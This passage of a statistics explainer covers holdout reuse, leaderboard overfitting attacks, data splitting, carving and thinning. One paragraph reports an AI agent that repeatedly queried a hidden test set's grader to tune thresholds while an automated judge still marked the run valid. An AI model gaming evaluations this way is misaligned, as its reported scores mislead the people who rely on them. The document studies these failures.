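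In the original version, Blum and Hardt keep the lists that are wrong on at most half of the points and discard the others instead of reversing them. This leaves about half as many votes and lowers the expected accuracy to Φ(√(k/(πn))), or 57% in the example above. They prove that, with probability two-thirds, the final list beats 50% by at least a constant multiple of √(k/n). Their proof allows the reported scores to be off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels, so rounding scores to a few decimal places does not prevent this overfitting.

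They also tested the construction on 12,000 simulated labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. The attacker doesn't need to know which 4,000 those are. The final list had a strongly inflated score on the leaderboard and an accuracy close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

### The same construction on language model benchmarks

Random guesses wouldn't win a real competition, where good models score far above chance, so Allouah and Duchi adapted the majority vote to start from good models. For each of four language model benchmarks, they chose two models that tended to fail on different questions. They then created thousands of random routers, rules that send each question to one model or the other. The final router sent each question to whichever model most of the retained routers had chosen.

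One part of each benchmark supplied the feedback, and a held-out part was used only at the end. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Across 250 trials per benchmark, the experiment measured how often the final router beat all the genuine models on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

Even when the leaderboard reported a score only if it set a new record, this happened in 48.5% of trials on average. The rate ranged from 0.8% on the HELM Lite benchmark to 76% on LiveBench. The average rose to 95.2% with a second kind of leaderboard, which published a router's results on every task unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The final router did not come first on the held-out part in any trial.

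These experiments use real benchmark questions and real model answers, but the submissions are a deliberate attack. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the same weakness affects ordinary model development.

### Ordinary routes to the same leak

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lists several of the routine reasons developers consult holdout sets, including choosing variables, deciding when to stop training and tuning hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training begins). The harm from these uses depends mainly on whether the developer picks one model from a limited set or combines many holdout results into a new one.

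Suppose an engineer trains a model with each of 50 hyperparameter settings and keeps the one with the best holdout score. If all 50 models have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated mistakes, and the holdout set has 10,000 points, the best score will be too high by about 0.7 percentage points.

Early stopping works much the same way. The engineer scores her model on the holdout set after each pass through the training data and stops when the score no longer improves. Or she saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass and later picks the one with the best score. In a single training run, the holdout scores don't change how the model develops, only which version she keeps. With 50 passes, she has at most 50 models to choose from, and the union bound covers all of them.

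The risk increases when each of her choices builds on the previous ones. She might choose a learning rate by its holdout score, then choose a network size for that learning rate in the same way. If she makes ten such decisions with 50 options each, and the options at each step depend only on her earlier choices, she could end up with any of 50¹⁰ models (about 10¹⁷). With 10,000 holdout points, the union bound for that many models gives a margin of 4.6 percentage points, twice the margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance. This is still far below the errors that the majority vote can produce with enough submissions.

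Choosing variables by their holdout correlations is more dangerous, as the 63% simulation shows, because the final model combines hundreds of small chance errors. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models by averaging or voting, carry a similar risk. An engineer who scores hundreds of candidate models on the holdout set, keeps those that do slightly better than expected and combines their predictions by vote follows nearly the same steps as Blum and Hardt's attacker, even if she only wants a better model.

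AI agents can also tune against a hidden test set automatically. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running on the language model GLM-5.2, that built legitimate classifiers but tuned their decision thresholds on the hidden test set. A threshold is the confidence level at which a classifier switches from one label to the other. The agent wrote a script that repeatedly sent candidate thresholds to the grading service and kept those with the highest accuracy. The log recorded 128 calls to the grader, but an automated judge still marked the run as valid. The analysis attributes most of the reported improvement over earlier methods to this tuning. The agent kept only three thresholds, one per dataset, so some of the gain might carry over to new data, but the test score can no longer show how much.

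### What the worst case assumes

The attacker in the majority-vote construction knows that a random list has a true accuracy of 50%, so she can tell that any difference from 50% is chance error and exploit all of it. An ordinary developer whose score rises from 87.0% to 87.3% can't tell how much of the increase is real, so when she acts on it, she picks up some genuine improvement along with the noise. Mathematical results on the limits of adaptive analysis often assume an adversary with an advantage like the attacker's. The hardness results that Dwork and colleagues cite, for example, concern an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data.

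The attacker also submits unrelated lists and remembers every result. Real developers mostly submit variations on a few good models, which share many of their errors and so provide fewer separate errors to combine. They also tend to keep their best model and discard the rest, along with the information in their scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may explain why overfitting to a holdout set is sometimes not serious in practice, provided that analysts use the set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best.

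*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The competitors were trying to build good models and faced limits on how often they could submit. An automated system with unlimited access to a grader can make thousands of submissions and store every score, which removes two of the practical obstacles to worst-case overfitting.

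## What it costs to split the data into k independent pieces

If 53% of the "Tuesday" emails in one holdout set are spam by chance, that excess will not tend to recur in a second holdout set from the same population. An analyst can therefore avoid overfitting by using new data for each step. New data are often expensive or impossible to collect, so most analysts divide the data they already have. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method, in which the analyst randomly divides the dataset into k disjoint parts and runs each of k analyses on a different part. The ordinary split into a training set and a holdout set is the case k = 2.

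According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), splitting the data into independent pieces was for a long time the only method known to be safe for adaptive analysis in general. The paper also calls it "prohibitively expensive" for analyses with several adaptive steps.

### Why a fresh piece gives a valid answer

Suppose an analyst has used pieces 1 to i − 1 and chosen her next query based on all the results so far. Piece i played no part in that choice. If the data points are independent draws from the population, piece i is also independent of the earlier pieces, so it is a fresh random sample for that query, just as if she had collected it after choosing the query.

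Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies again. For every possible feedback history h from the earlier pieces,

P(answer i is off by τ or more | history h) ≤ 2·exp(−2τ²nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of points in piece i. The bound is the same for every history, so it doesn't matter how the history led her to the query. The union bound then covers all k answers together.

In the chain of steps that Dwork and colleagues describe, reuse broke this guarantee because the earlier outputs came from the same data as the new answer. The guarantee holds with splitting because those outputs come from other data. In the earlier example with 20 possible second questions, the first answer can still lead the analyst to any of the 20, but she will get a misleading answer from a fresh second piece only 5% of the time.

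In the sign example, an analyst with 1,000 data points and 100 useless attributes got a false signal of about 0.25 when she chose the signs and tested the weighted sum on the same data. If she instead chooses the signs on 500 points and tests the sum on the other 500, the expected result is zero, with a standard error of 0.045.

The analyst can choose the next question by any method, such as plotting the pieces already used, reading individual records or following a hunch. Smith (2017) writes in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the analyst can "truly ignore adaptivity" and use all the tools of classical statistics. These include the usual confidence intervals, as Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) note in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*.

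In return, she can use each piece for only one step. If she revises the model because of a disappointing score on piece 3 and then scores it on piece 3 again, she is back to reusing data. She can still explore used pieces for ideas or add them to her training data, but she can't use them to get a trustworthy estimate for a question they helped to shape.

Splitting removes adaptive dependence, but selection and repeated testing remain, so an analyst who runs many tests still needs a correction such as Bonferroni's.

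### The cost in data points

Suppose the analyst wants all k answers to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β. Each piece has n/k points, and each answer can have a failure probability of β/k. Setting 2·exp(−2τ²n/k) equal to β/k and solving for n gives

n = k · ln(2k/β) / (2τ²).

The factor of k in front is the only difference between this formula and the one for k queries fixed in advance, so splitting takes exactly k times as much data.

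For example, with k = 50, τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2,000) = 7.60, and dividing it by 2τ² = 0.0008 gives about 9,500 points. That is enough for 50 queries fixed in advance. If the analyst wants to choose each query after seeing the previous answer, she needs a separate 9,500 points for each one, or about 475,000 in total.

An analyst who can't get more data loses precision instead. Each estimate uses n/k data points rather than n, so its standard error is √k times as large. With 10,000 data points, 50 queries fixed in advance can all use the full dataset, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. Splitting the data into 50 pieces of 200 raises the margin to 13.8 percentage points, so a classifier that scores 87% on its piece could have a true accuracy as low as 73%.

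In the worst case, reusing the whole sample requires data roughly in proportion to k, just as splitting does. Smith gives the expected error of k adaptive queries as at least the order of √(k/n) when the analyst reuses the sample and gets plain averages, and √(k·log k/n) when she splits it. But an analyst who reuses her data makes errors that large only if her choices closely follow the sample's chance errors, and she can't tell from her results whether they did. An analyst who splits always has to base each answer on a fraction of her data, but she knows her margin of error. Adding noise to the answers can reduce the growth in required data from k to √k, although Rogers and colleagues found that the proven guarantees beat splitting only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large.

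The pieces don't have to be the same size, which can save a lot of data. Suppose the analyst needs a margin of 2 percentage points only for her final result, and 5 is good enough for the 49 earlier steps. Each earlier step needs about 1,520 samples and the last needs 9,500, so the total is about 84,000 instead of 475,000. The larger margin makes her more likely to make a wrong choice in an earlier step, but it doesn't bias the final estimate.

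Smith points out that the analyst has to know k before splitting the data. If she splits it into ten pieces and uses only three, her estimates are less precise than they could have been. If she needs an eleventh piece, she has no fresh data left.

### The cost in power

For hypothesis tests, smaller pieces mean lower power. Suppose the whole sample would detect a certain effect with 80% power at the 5% level, using a two-sided test. The effect must then be 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the cut-off, plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. In a piece with n/k points, the same effect is only 2.80/√k standard errors from zero, and the power is approximately

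Φ(2.80/√k − 1.96),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The last column of the table gives the average size of the significant estimates, as a multiple of the true effect.

| Number of pieces | Standard error (whole sample = 1) | Power in each piece | Average exaggeration if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 80% | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 1.4 | 51% | 1.4 times |
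| 5 | 2.2 | 24% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 3.2 | 14% | 2.8 times |

If a test on the full sample has a good chance of finding the effect, splitting the sample in two reduces that chance to about 50%. With ten pieces, a test on one piece misses the effect about six times out of seven. An analyst who abandons a line of inquiry after one non-significant result will therefore often miss a real effect.

The estimates that do reach significance are too large. With ten pieces, the true effect is only 0.89 standard errors from zero, but an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 2.2 times the true effect. About one significant estimate in 65 has the wrong sign.

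This exaggeration is often called the winner's curse, and *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that it gets steadily worse as power falls. The paper also shows that when power is below 50%, confidence intervals for significant results contain the true effect less often than their stated level. In the ten-piece case, 95% intervals for significant results contain it only about 81% of the time. The intervals still have 95% coverage across all results, so the analyst can avoid the problem by reporting every estimate, significant or not.

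Many studies have low power even before anyone splits their data. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median randomised trial in its collection had 13% power. At that power, statistically significant results would exaggerate the true effect by a factor of about 2.9. Dividing a well-designed trial into ten pieces would leave each with about that much power.

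An analyst can instead keep the power at 80% and collect more data. A single test at the 5% level needs (2.80/0.1)², or about 785, points to detect a mean that differs from a fixed value by 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows how many points ten such tests need.

| Ten tests, each with 80% power | Level of each test | Total data points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, with Bonferroni correction | 0.005 | 1,330 |
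| Split, without correction | 0.05 | 7,850 |
| Split, with Bonferroni correction | 0.005 | 13,300 |

The second row makes splitting look better than it is, because ten uncorrected tests have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no real effects. With the same protection against false alarms, splitting again needs ten times as much data as fixing the tests in advance.

Splitting can quickly make a language model test set too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies the same kind of formula to comparisons between two models that answer the same questions. Under his assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. If a developer divided 1,000 questions into ten pieces, each piece could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. HumanEval, a popular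 test of Python coding, has 164 questions, too few to reliably detect a 3-point difference even without splitting.

### Paying by the round

Several queries can safely share a piece if they are chosen at the same time, because none of them depends on another's answer. Dwork and colleagues observe that an analyst who knew where each round of adaptivity began would need fresh data only between rounds, so her total sample size would grow with the number of rounds instead of the number of queries.

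For this calculation it is convenient to count the first batch of queries as a round too, as Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) do in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analysis with r rounds then needs r pieces. If it contains m queries in total, each can have a failure probability of β/m, and the data requirement is

n = r · ln(2m/β) / (2τ²).

The table gives the total for τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05.

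| Rounds (r) | 50 queries | 1,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 13,200 | 21,900 |
| 5 | 47,500 | 66,200 | 109,000 |
| 50 | 475,000 | 662,000 | 1,094,000 |

The data needed slightly more than doubles when the number of queries rises from 50 to a million, but it grows 50-fold when the number of rounds rises from one to 50. An engineer who redesigned her model after each of 1,000 scores would need about 13 million data points. If she prepared the 1,000 models in batches of 200 and looked at the scores only after each batch, she would need 66,200, though she would learn from her results less often.

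Splitting also works well against the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard. The attacker writes all 1,000 random lists before seeing any scores, so the attack has only two rounds. If the organiser scores the random lists on 5,000 of the 10,000 labels and the final list on the other 5,000, the final list's expected score is 50% instead of about 60%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

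In simulations by Liu and colleagues, one program ran 1,000 queries about single attributes and then built a final query from the answers. The typical error was 0.050 without any protection and 0.028 with splitting, the lowest of the four methods tested. When the program ran only 10 queries before the last one, splitting gave the largest error, 0.0015 compared with 0.0006 for no protection, because there was little overfitting to remove and the smaller pieces made the answers less precise. In another program, each of 1,000 queries depended on earlier answers. Splitting reduced the error only from 0.066 to 0.050, while adding noise reduced it to 0.036.

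Before splitting the data, the analyst needs an upper limit on the number of rounds. AdaptFun, a tool by Liu and colleagues, calculates this limit from the code of an analysis. It gave tight limits for most of their 25 test programs, though it took too long on three with complicated loops. It can't calculate a limit when a person decides what to do next after looking at the results, so the analyst then has to set her own and stop when she reaches it.

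### Smaller training sets and rare cases

An engineer can't train on examples while she is reserving them for testing. If she has 500,000 labelled examples and sets aside 475,000 for 50 adaptive tests, only 25,000 remain for her first model. She can add each test piece to the training data once she has used it, so the model she tests on the last piece could train on about 490,000 examples. But this makes models from different rounds hard to compare, since a later model may do better simply because it had more training data.

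If she instead fits a separate model within each piece, the loss can be severe. In a linear regression with 50 normally distributed explanatory variables, errors in the fitted weights add to the noise that no model could predict. They increase the average squared prediction error by about 5% with 1,000 rows and double it with 100. The analyst could conclude that her variables are of little use when the problem is that each piece is too small to estimate 50 weights accurately.

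As the number of pieces grows, rare subgroups are the first to become too small to analyze. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare form of a disease, and a diagnostic test is right for 80% of them. With all 100 patients, the standard error of the test's estimated accuracy is 4 percentage points. If the data were split into ten pieces, each would have about 10 of these patients, and the standard error would be nearly 13 points. With 50 pieces, each would have two on average, and about seven pieces would have none. The analyst could avoid empty pieces by dividing these patients evenly among the pieces, but she would still learn very little from two patients per piece.

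Splitting the data also makes rare events harder to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a tester who declares a model safe if it produces no harmful output on a set of test prompts. If the model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, the tester needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. With all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, the model would pass only 0.5% of the time. It would pass 7% of the time with half of those prompts and 35% of the time with one-fifth.

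### What makes a division valid

The argument for splitting depends on the pieces being independent, and an analyst can lose that independence without noticing.

**The division must be unrelated to the data's values.** If the data points are independent draws from one population, the first and second halves of the file will do. But files are often ordered. A hospital might list its patients by ward, or a company might list its oldest customers first, and the first half would then represent a different population from the second. Random division protects against any such pattern, including ones the analyst doesn't know about.

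**The data must be split before the analysis begins.** An analyst who has explored the full dataset can't make part of it fresh by setting it aside afterwards. She can learn something about an unused piece even from a summary of the whole dataset. Suppose each half of her data contains the same number of "Tuesday" emails, and she knows that exactly 50% of these emails overall are spam. If 53% of those in the first half are spam, she can work out that the figure for the second half is 47%, and could then choose a rule that she knows will score well there. Rescaling an attribute by its overall average usually does little harm, but choosing attributes by their correlation with the label across the whole dataset can produce the same kind of false score as in the 63% simulation.

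Smith points out that teams sharing a dataset must all split it the same way. Otherwise, one team may publish results from data that another team is holding in reserve, and once the second team reads the paper, it can no longer treat that data as fresh.

**The data must be split by independent unit, not by row.** A dataset might have 10,000 scans from 200 patients. If the analyst assigns scans to pieces at random, nearly every patient will appear in several pieces. A model that has learned to recognise a patient's anatomy can then score well on a new piece without being able to diagnose new patients. The analyst should put all of a patient's scans in the same piece, and should also keep families, schools or hospitals together if their members resemble one another.

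MGSM, a set of maths problems for language models, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages. If a developer split the 2,500 rows at random into two halves, the chance that all ten versions of a question would land in the same half would be about 0.2%, so nearly every question would appear in both. The same would happen with rewordings of a question, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

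Related rows also reduce the effective sample size. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points for one of Anthropic's models, but allowing for shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as much. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. If a developer divided the passages into ten pieces, each piece would be equivalent to about 100. When rows within a unit are strongly alike, the n in the sample-size formulas should be the number of independent units.

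**Randomly splitting a time series may not give independent pieces.** Electricity demand at 3 p.m. is usually close to demand at 2 p.m. If an analyst assigns hours to pieces at random, most hours in one piece will have a close neighbour in another, so the pieces will share many of the same chance fluctuations. She can reduce this dependence by assigning longer blocks, such as whole months, and leaving a gap between them.

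If she wants to predict the future, she should also use the pieces in date order, so that no model trains on data from after the period it is tested on. This makes it harder to treat the pieces as samples from one population. Spammers change their methods, for instance, so a filter's accuracy on March emails may differ from its accuracy on June emails for reasons other than chance. The margins in this section cover only sampling error, and a larger sample from March wouldn't help her predict what will change by June.

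## Dividing data between exploration and confirmation

Most analysts who split their data make only two pieces. They search one piece for promising hypotheses for as long as they like, then test the best ones on the other. A hospital with records of 10,000 patients might search 5,000 of them for groups that respond unusually well to a drug, then check the few most promising groups on the other 5,000. Exploring a larger share of the data makes the analyst more likely to find the right hypothesis but leaves her less power to test it.

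### How much data to explore

David Cox worked out this trade-off for a simple case in 1975. An analyst has a sample from each of m groups, and only one group has a mean above zero. She uses part of each sample to pick the group with the highest average, then tests that group on the rest of its sample. She succeeds if she picks the right group and the test is significant.

*A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) reprints Cox's results. The table shows the researcher's chance of success when the real effect is 4 standard errors in the group's full sample. The last column shows her chance if she tests the highest average in the full data, without splitting it, and corrects for the number of groups.

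| Groups | Significance level | Explore 20% | Explore 40% | Explore 60% | No split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 89% | 93% | 88% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 80% | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 60% | 79% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 54% | 64% | 53% | 82% |

A small exploration share is enough with two groups, because the right one is easy to pick. With ten groups, exploring more data helps because there are more chances for a useless one to rank first. A stricter final test requires more data for confirmation, which leaves less for exploration.

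Splitting had less power than the full-data test in every case Cox tabulated. With 40% of the data used for exploration, it kept between 64% and 97% of that test's power, and Cox put its efficiency at about 80%. That is a modest loss of power in exchange for being free to choose the hypothesis in any way. But the full-data test was possible only because Cox's analyst knew all the groups in advance.

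### A thousand listed hypotheses

Suppose a researcher lists 1,000 hypotheses before seeing her data. One is true, with an effect of 4 standard errors in the full sample. If she tests them all with a Bonferroni correction, a result must be at least 4.06 standard errors from zero to be significant, so she detects the true effect with probability Φ(4 − 4.06), or about 0.48.

If she splits the data in half instead, the same effect is only 4/√2, or 2.83, standard errors from zero in each half. She ranks all 1,000 hypotheses on the first half and tests the top five on the second. Among 999 false hypotheses, the fifth-largest result is typically about 2.83 standard errors from zero, so the true hypothesis has about an even chance of reaching the top five. If it does, its result on the second half must be at least 2.58 standard errors from zero, which happens with probability Φ(2.83 − 2.58), or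 0.60. Her chance of detecting the effect is therefore 0.50 × 0.60, or about 0.30.

Correcting for five tests instead of 1,000 makes the final test much easier to pass. But halving the data weakens the effect, and the true hypothesis has to get through two stages instead of one. Changing the division doesn't close the gap:

| Share explored | True hypothesis reaches top five | Passes the final test if it does | Overall |
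|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 81% | 17% |
| 40% | 38% | 70% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% | 21% |

With an equal split, testing the top ten also gives about a 30% chance, and testing only the top one gives a 23% chance. The researcher can raise her chance to about 34% by using the first half to predict the direction of each effect and running one-sided tests on the second, but that is still well below 48%.

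One advantage of splitting is that an interval computed on fresh data is reliable whichever candidate the researcher picks. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking a winner from a set of candidates, one with a true value of 4 standard errors and the rest with a true value of zero. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with a true value of zero won. Neufeld and colleagues argue that researchers should want intervals that are reliable for any pick, because otherwise they are most overconfident when they have picked wrongly, but accept that others may care more about the overall rate.

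### Hypotheses that nobody listed

A researcher who can list her hypotheses in advance should usually test them on all the data. Splitting is more useful when she can't. In the example above, if she had only a 50% chance of thinking of the true hypothesis in advance, her chance of detecting it with the Bonferroni correction would fall to 24%. Splitting would still give her a 30% chance, provided that exploring the data led her to the hypothesis. The two methods are equally likely to detect it when her chance of listing it in advance is about 62%.

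Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, study this choice for social science experiments. The usual safeguard is a pre-analysis plan, a list of tests that researchers register before they see the data. Fafchamps and Labonne propose that a third party split the data and withhold one part. The researchers explore the other part, present their findings and revise the analysis in response to referees. Once a journal accepts the paper, they run the final analysis on the withheld data, and the journal publishes those results whatever they are.

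Their main comparison has 100 possible hypotheses, of which one is true. A researcher following the plan tests ten of them on the full sample. The split-sample researcher tests all 100 on one half and retests the significant ones on the other, with a Bonferroni correction. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the plan always had more power if it was certain to include the true hypothesis. If the chance of including it was 75%, splitting had more power with more than 2,300 participants. That threshold fell to 1,500 participants at a 50% chance and 700 at 25%. Of the three divisions they tried (30/70, 50/50 and 70/30), an equal split had the most power at every sample size.

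The comparison favours splitting in one way, because only the split-sample researcher considers all 100 hypotheses. With 1,600 participants, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 standard errors from zero. By the same formulas, a plan listing all 100 hypotheses would detect it with probability 0.70, compared with about 0.47 for splitting. So the case for splitting depends on hypotheses that researchers could not have listed in advance, and nobody can measure how often a real study has them. Fafchamps and Labonne also advise against splitting when each participant is expensive and the sample is therefore small.

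Researchers often deliberately leave tests out of an analysis plan because each added test reduces the power of the others. In *Highly Powered Analysis Plans*, Anderson and Magruder suggest ways to reduce this loss of power. One is to combine related outcomes into an index, with weights chosen from the data to increase power. Another is to arrange the tests in a gated tree, where some tests are run only if earlier ones succeed.

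A researcher can also combine the two approaches, as Fafchamps and Labonne point out, by registering her main hypotheses for testing on the full sample and exploring half of it for additional ones. She should settle on her exploratory hypotheses before running the full-sample tests, because the results of those tests would give her information about the half she is holding back.

### Data carving

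An analyst who splits her data ignores the exploration half when she runs the final test, even though picking a hypothesis may use only a little of the information in that half. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) show how to use the rest in the final test, a method they call data carving. They require the test to be valid conditional on the hypothesis having been selected.

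For example, scientists might measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those that come out more than 1 away from zero. Among the tested quantities whose true value is zero, 16% give a result beyond the usual cut-off of 1.96, instead of the intended 5%. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 restores the 5% error rate among tested quantities.

Carving applies this correction to split data:

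1. The analyst uses a precisely defined rule to choose a hypothesis from the exploration half.
2. She works out which other versions of the exploration half would have led the rule to the same choice.
3. She calculates how the test statistic for the full data would vary if there were no effect, counting only those versions.
4. She declares an effect if her actual result is extreme by that standard.

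Suppose an analyst has two measurements of the same quantity, each with a standard error of 1, and investigates only if the first exceeds 3. Data splitting uses only the second measurement. Data carving uses the sum of both and compares it with the sums expected when the first exceeds 3. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement would almost always exceed 3, so carving needs little correction for the selection and uses nearly all the information in both measurements. A confidence interval from splitting would then be about 41% longer than one from carving. If the true value is far below 3, a first measurement that exceeds 3 will barely do so, however far below the true value is. It therefore adds almost no information, and carving does about as well as splitting.

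Fithian and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 rows and 200 variables, seven of which had real effects. They chose variables with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. Power in the table is the chance of detecting a real variable in runs where the lasso had found all seven.

| Rows used for exploration | Lasso finds all seven | Power with splitting | Power with carving |
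|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 93% | 99% |
| 75 | 68% | 47% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | – | 80% |

With splitting, an analyst who explores 75 rows has only 25 left to test about 16 selected variables, and her power falls by half. Carving lets her explore as many rows with almost no loss of power.

Power fell surprisingly sharply when the last few rows were used for exploration, from 91% with 98 rows to 86% with 99 and 80% with all 100. Fithian and colleagues could not explain why. Later work reviewed by Neufeld and colleagues suggests that when an analyst uses the full data to choose a hypothesis, and that hypothesis only narrowly beats the others, the corrected interval can be extremely wide. Adding a little randomness to the choice makes the intervals much shorter, and holding back a row or two may have a similar effect.

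Fithian and colleagues also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a test based on splitting is inadmissible, meaning that some other test with the same limit on false alarms never has less power and sometimes has more. They assumed that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as the normal or binomial, with unknown parameters.

The main practical obstacle is step 2, where the analyst has to describe mathematically every dataset that would have led to the same choice. Neufeld and colleagues also note that software for carving is not readily available. Researchers have gradually widened the use of carving. *Bootstrap inference after using multiple queries for model selection* (2016) provides tools that don't require a specific distribution, and *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) covers logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes.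 *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) uses flow-based generative models, which learn to turn simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution.

### Repeated splitting

Cox's main objection to splitting was that two people could apply the same method to the same data and get different answers because they split it differently. To measure how much this matters, Vovk simulated ten datasets from Cox's two-group case with an effect of 2 standard errors, and split each one at random 100 times. Whether a dataset gave a significant result depended strongly on the split. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), a review of methods for data with many variables, calls this a "p-value lottery".

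One remedy is to split many times and combine the results. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-values for high-dimensional regression*, do this for regressions with more variables than data points. In its simplest form the procedure is:

1. Split the data in half at random and select variables on the first half.
2. Calculate a P value for each selected variable on the second half, and multiply it by the number of variables selected. Give every other variable a P value of 1.
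3. Repeat with, say, 100 random splits.
4. For each variable, take the median of its 100 P values and double it.

The median P value must be doubled because the splits share data, so their false positives tend to occur together. For a variable with no effect, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a P value of 0.025 or less. Across many datasets, then, an average of at most 2.5% of splits give P values that low. The median is that low only when at least half of a dataset's P values are. This can happen in at most 5% of datasets, since otherwise the average would exceed 2.5%. For a variable with no effect, the doubled median is therefore 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

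For the method to work in regression, the selection step must be very likely to keep every variable that matters, because omitting one can make an irrelevant variable correlated with it look important. The step must also select fewer variables than there are data points in the second half, or the analyst can't fit an ordinary regression there. In their experiments, Meinshausen and colleagues usually found far fewer false positives than with a single split, and slightly more true positives.

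Vovk proposes replacing P values with e-values, which need no doubling. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however closely related they are, so an analyst can average the results of 100 splits. Large values are evidence of an effect, but to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, she would need an e-value of 20. Vovk instead uses a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which treats about 3.2 as comparable to a P value of 0.05. Different splits may also pick different groups, so a high average in Cox's example shows that some group has an effect but not which one.

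### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every data point for both purposes by swapping the roles of the two halves. Suppose a trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo by coin toss, and an analyst wants to estimate the drug's average effect on blood pressure. Age and weight also affect blood pressure, so she can make the estimate more precise by subtracting a prediction based on them. She fits the prediction model on half A, subtracts its predictions from the readings in half B, and compares the drug and placebo groups there. Then she repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates.

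Neither estimate uses a model fitted to its own data. Each has a standard error about √2 times that of a full-sample estimate, but averaging the two removes this loss. If age and weight account for half the variation in blood pressure, the final standard error is about 30% smaller than it would be without the predictions.

This works because she fixed the question in advance, so both halves estimate the same number. It doesn't help the researcher with 1,000 hypotheses. If she picks hypothesis 17 using half A and hypothesis 640 using half B, she has no common quantity to average. She can test each on the opposite half, but each test uses only half the data.

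### Splitting each observation

Splitting by row doesn't help when each candidate has only one row. Suppose a health authority has a single infection count for each of 50 hospitals and wants to know the true infection rate at the hospital with the lowest count. That count is probably low partly by luck. If the authority splits the hospitals into two groups of 25 and picks the one with the lowest count in the first group, the counts from the second group contain no information about that hospital.

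Data thinning divides each observation instead. The authority assigns each infection to pile A or pile B by tossing a coin. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently, each hospital's two piles are independent. The authority can then pick the hospital with the fewest infections in pile A and estimate its expected count by doubling its pile B count.

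A similar method works for a measurement Y from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ. The analyst draws a random number ζ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/2, and forms two pieces:

Y₁ = Y/2 + ζ and Y₂ = Y/2 − ζ.

The two pieces both contain Y/2, which makes them rise and fall together, but ζ moves them in opposite directions. With this amount of noise, the two effects cancel exactly and the pieces are independent. Each contains half the information about the mean, as if the analyst had split a sample in half. She can also divide the information unequally by changing the weights and the noise.

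The method depends on knowing the distribution. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the analyst assumes 0.8, she adds too little noise and the pieces have a correlation of about 0.22. Chance errors then carry over from the exploration piece to the confirmation piece. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) covers several other families of distributions, though for many of them the analyst must know one parameter in advance. Single yes-or-no observations, such as whether a classifier labelled an email correctly, can't be thinned.

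*Data fission* (Leiner and colleagues, 2021) allows the two pieces to depend on each other, as long as the analyst knows how they are related. With yes-or-no data, for example, she could make a copy in which each value has a 20% chance of being flipped, explore that copy, and then analyse the original values while allowing for what the copy had already revealed. This extends the idea to data that can't be thinned, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that the final calculation can be surprisingly hard and that standard software can't do it.

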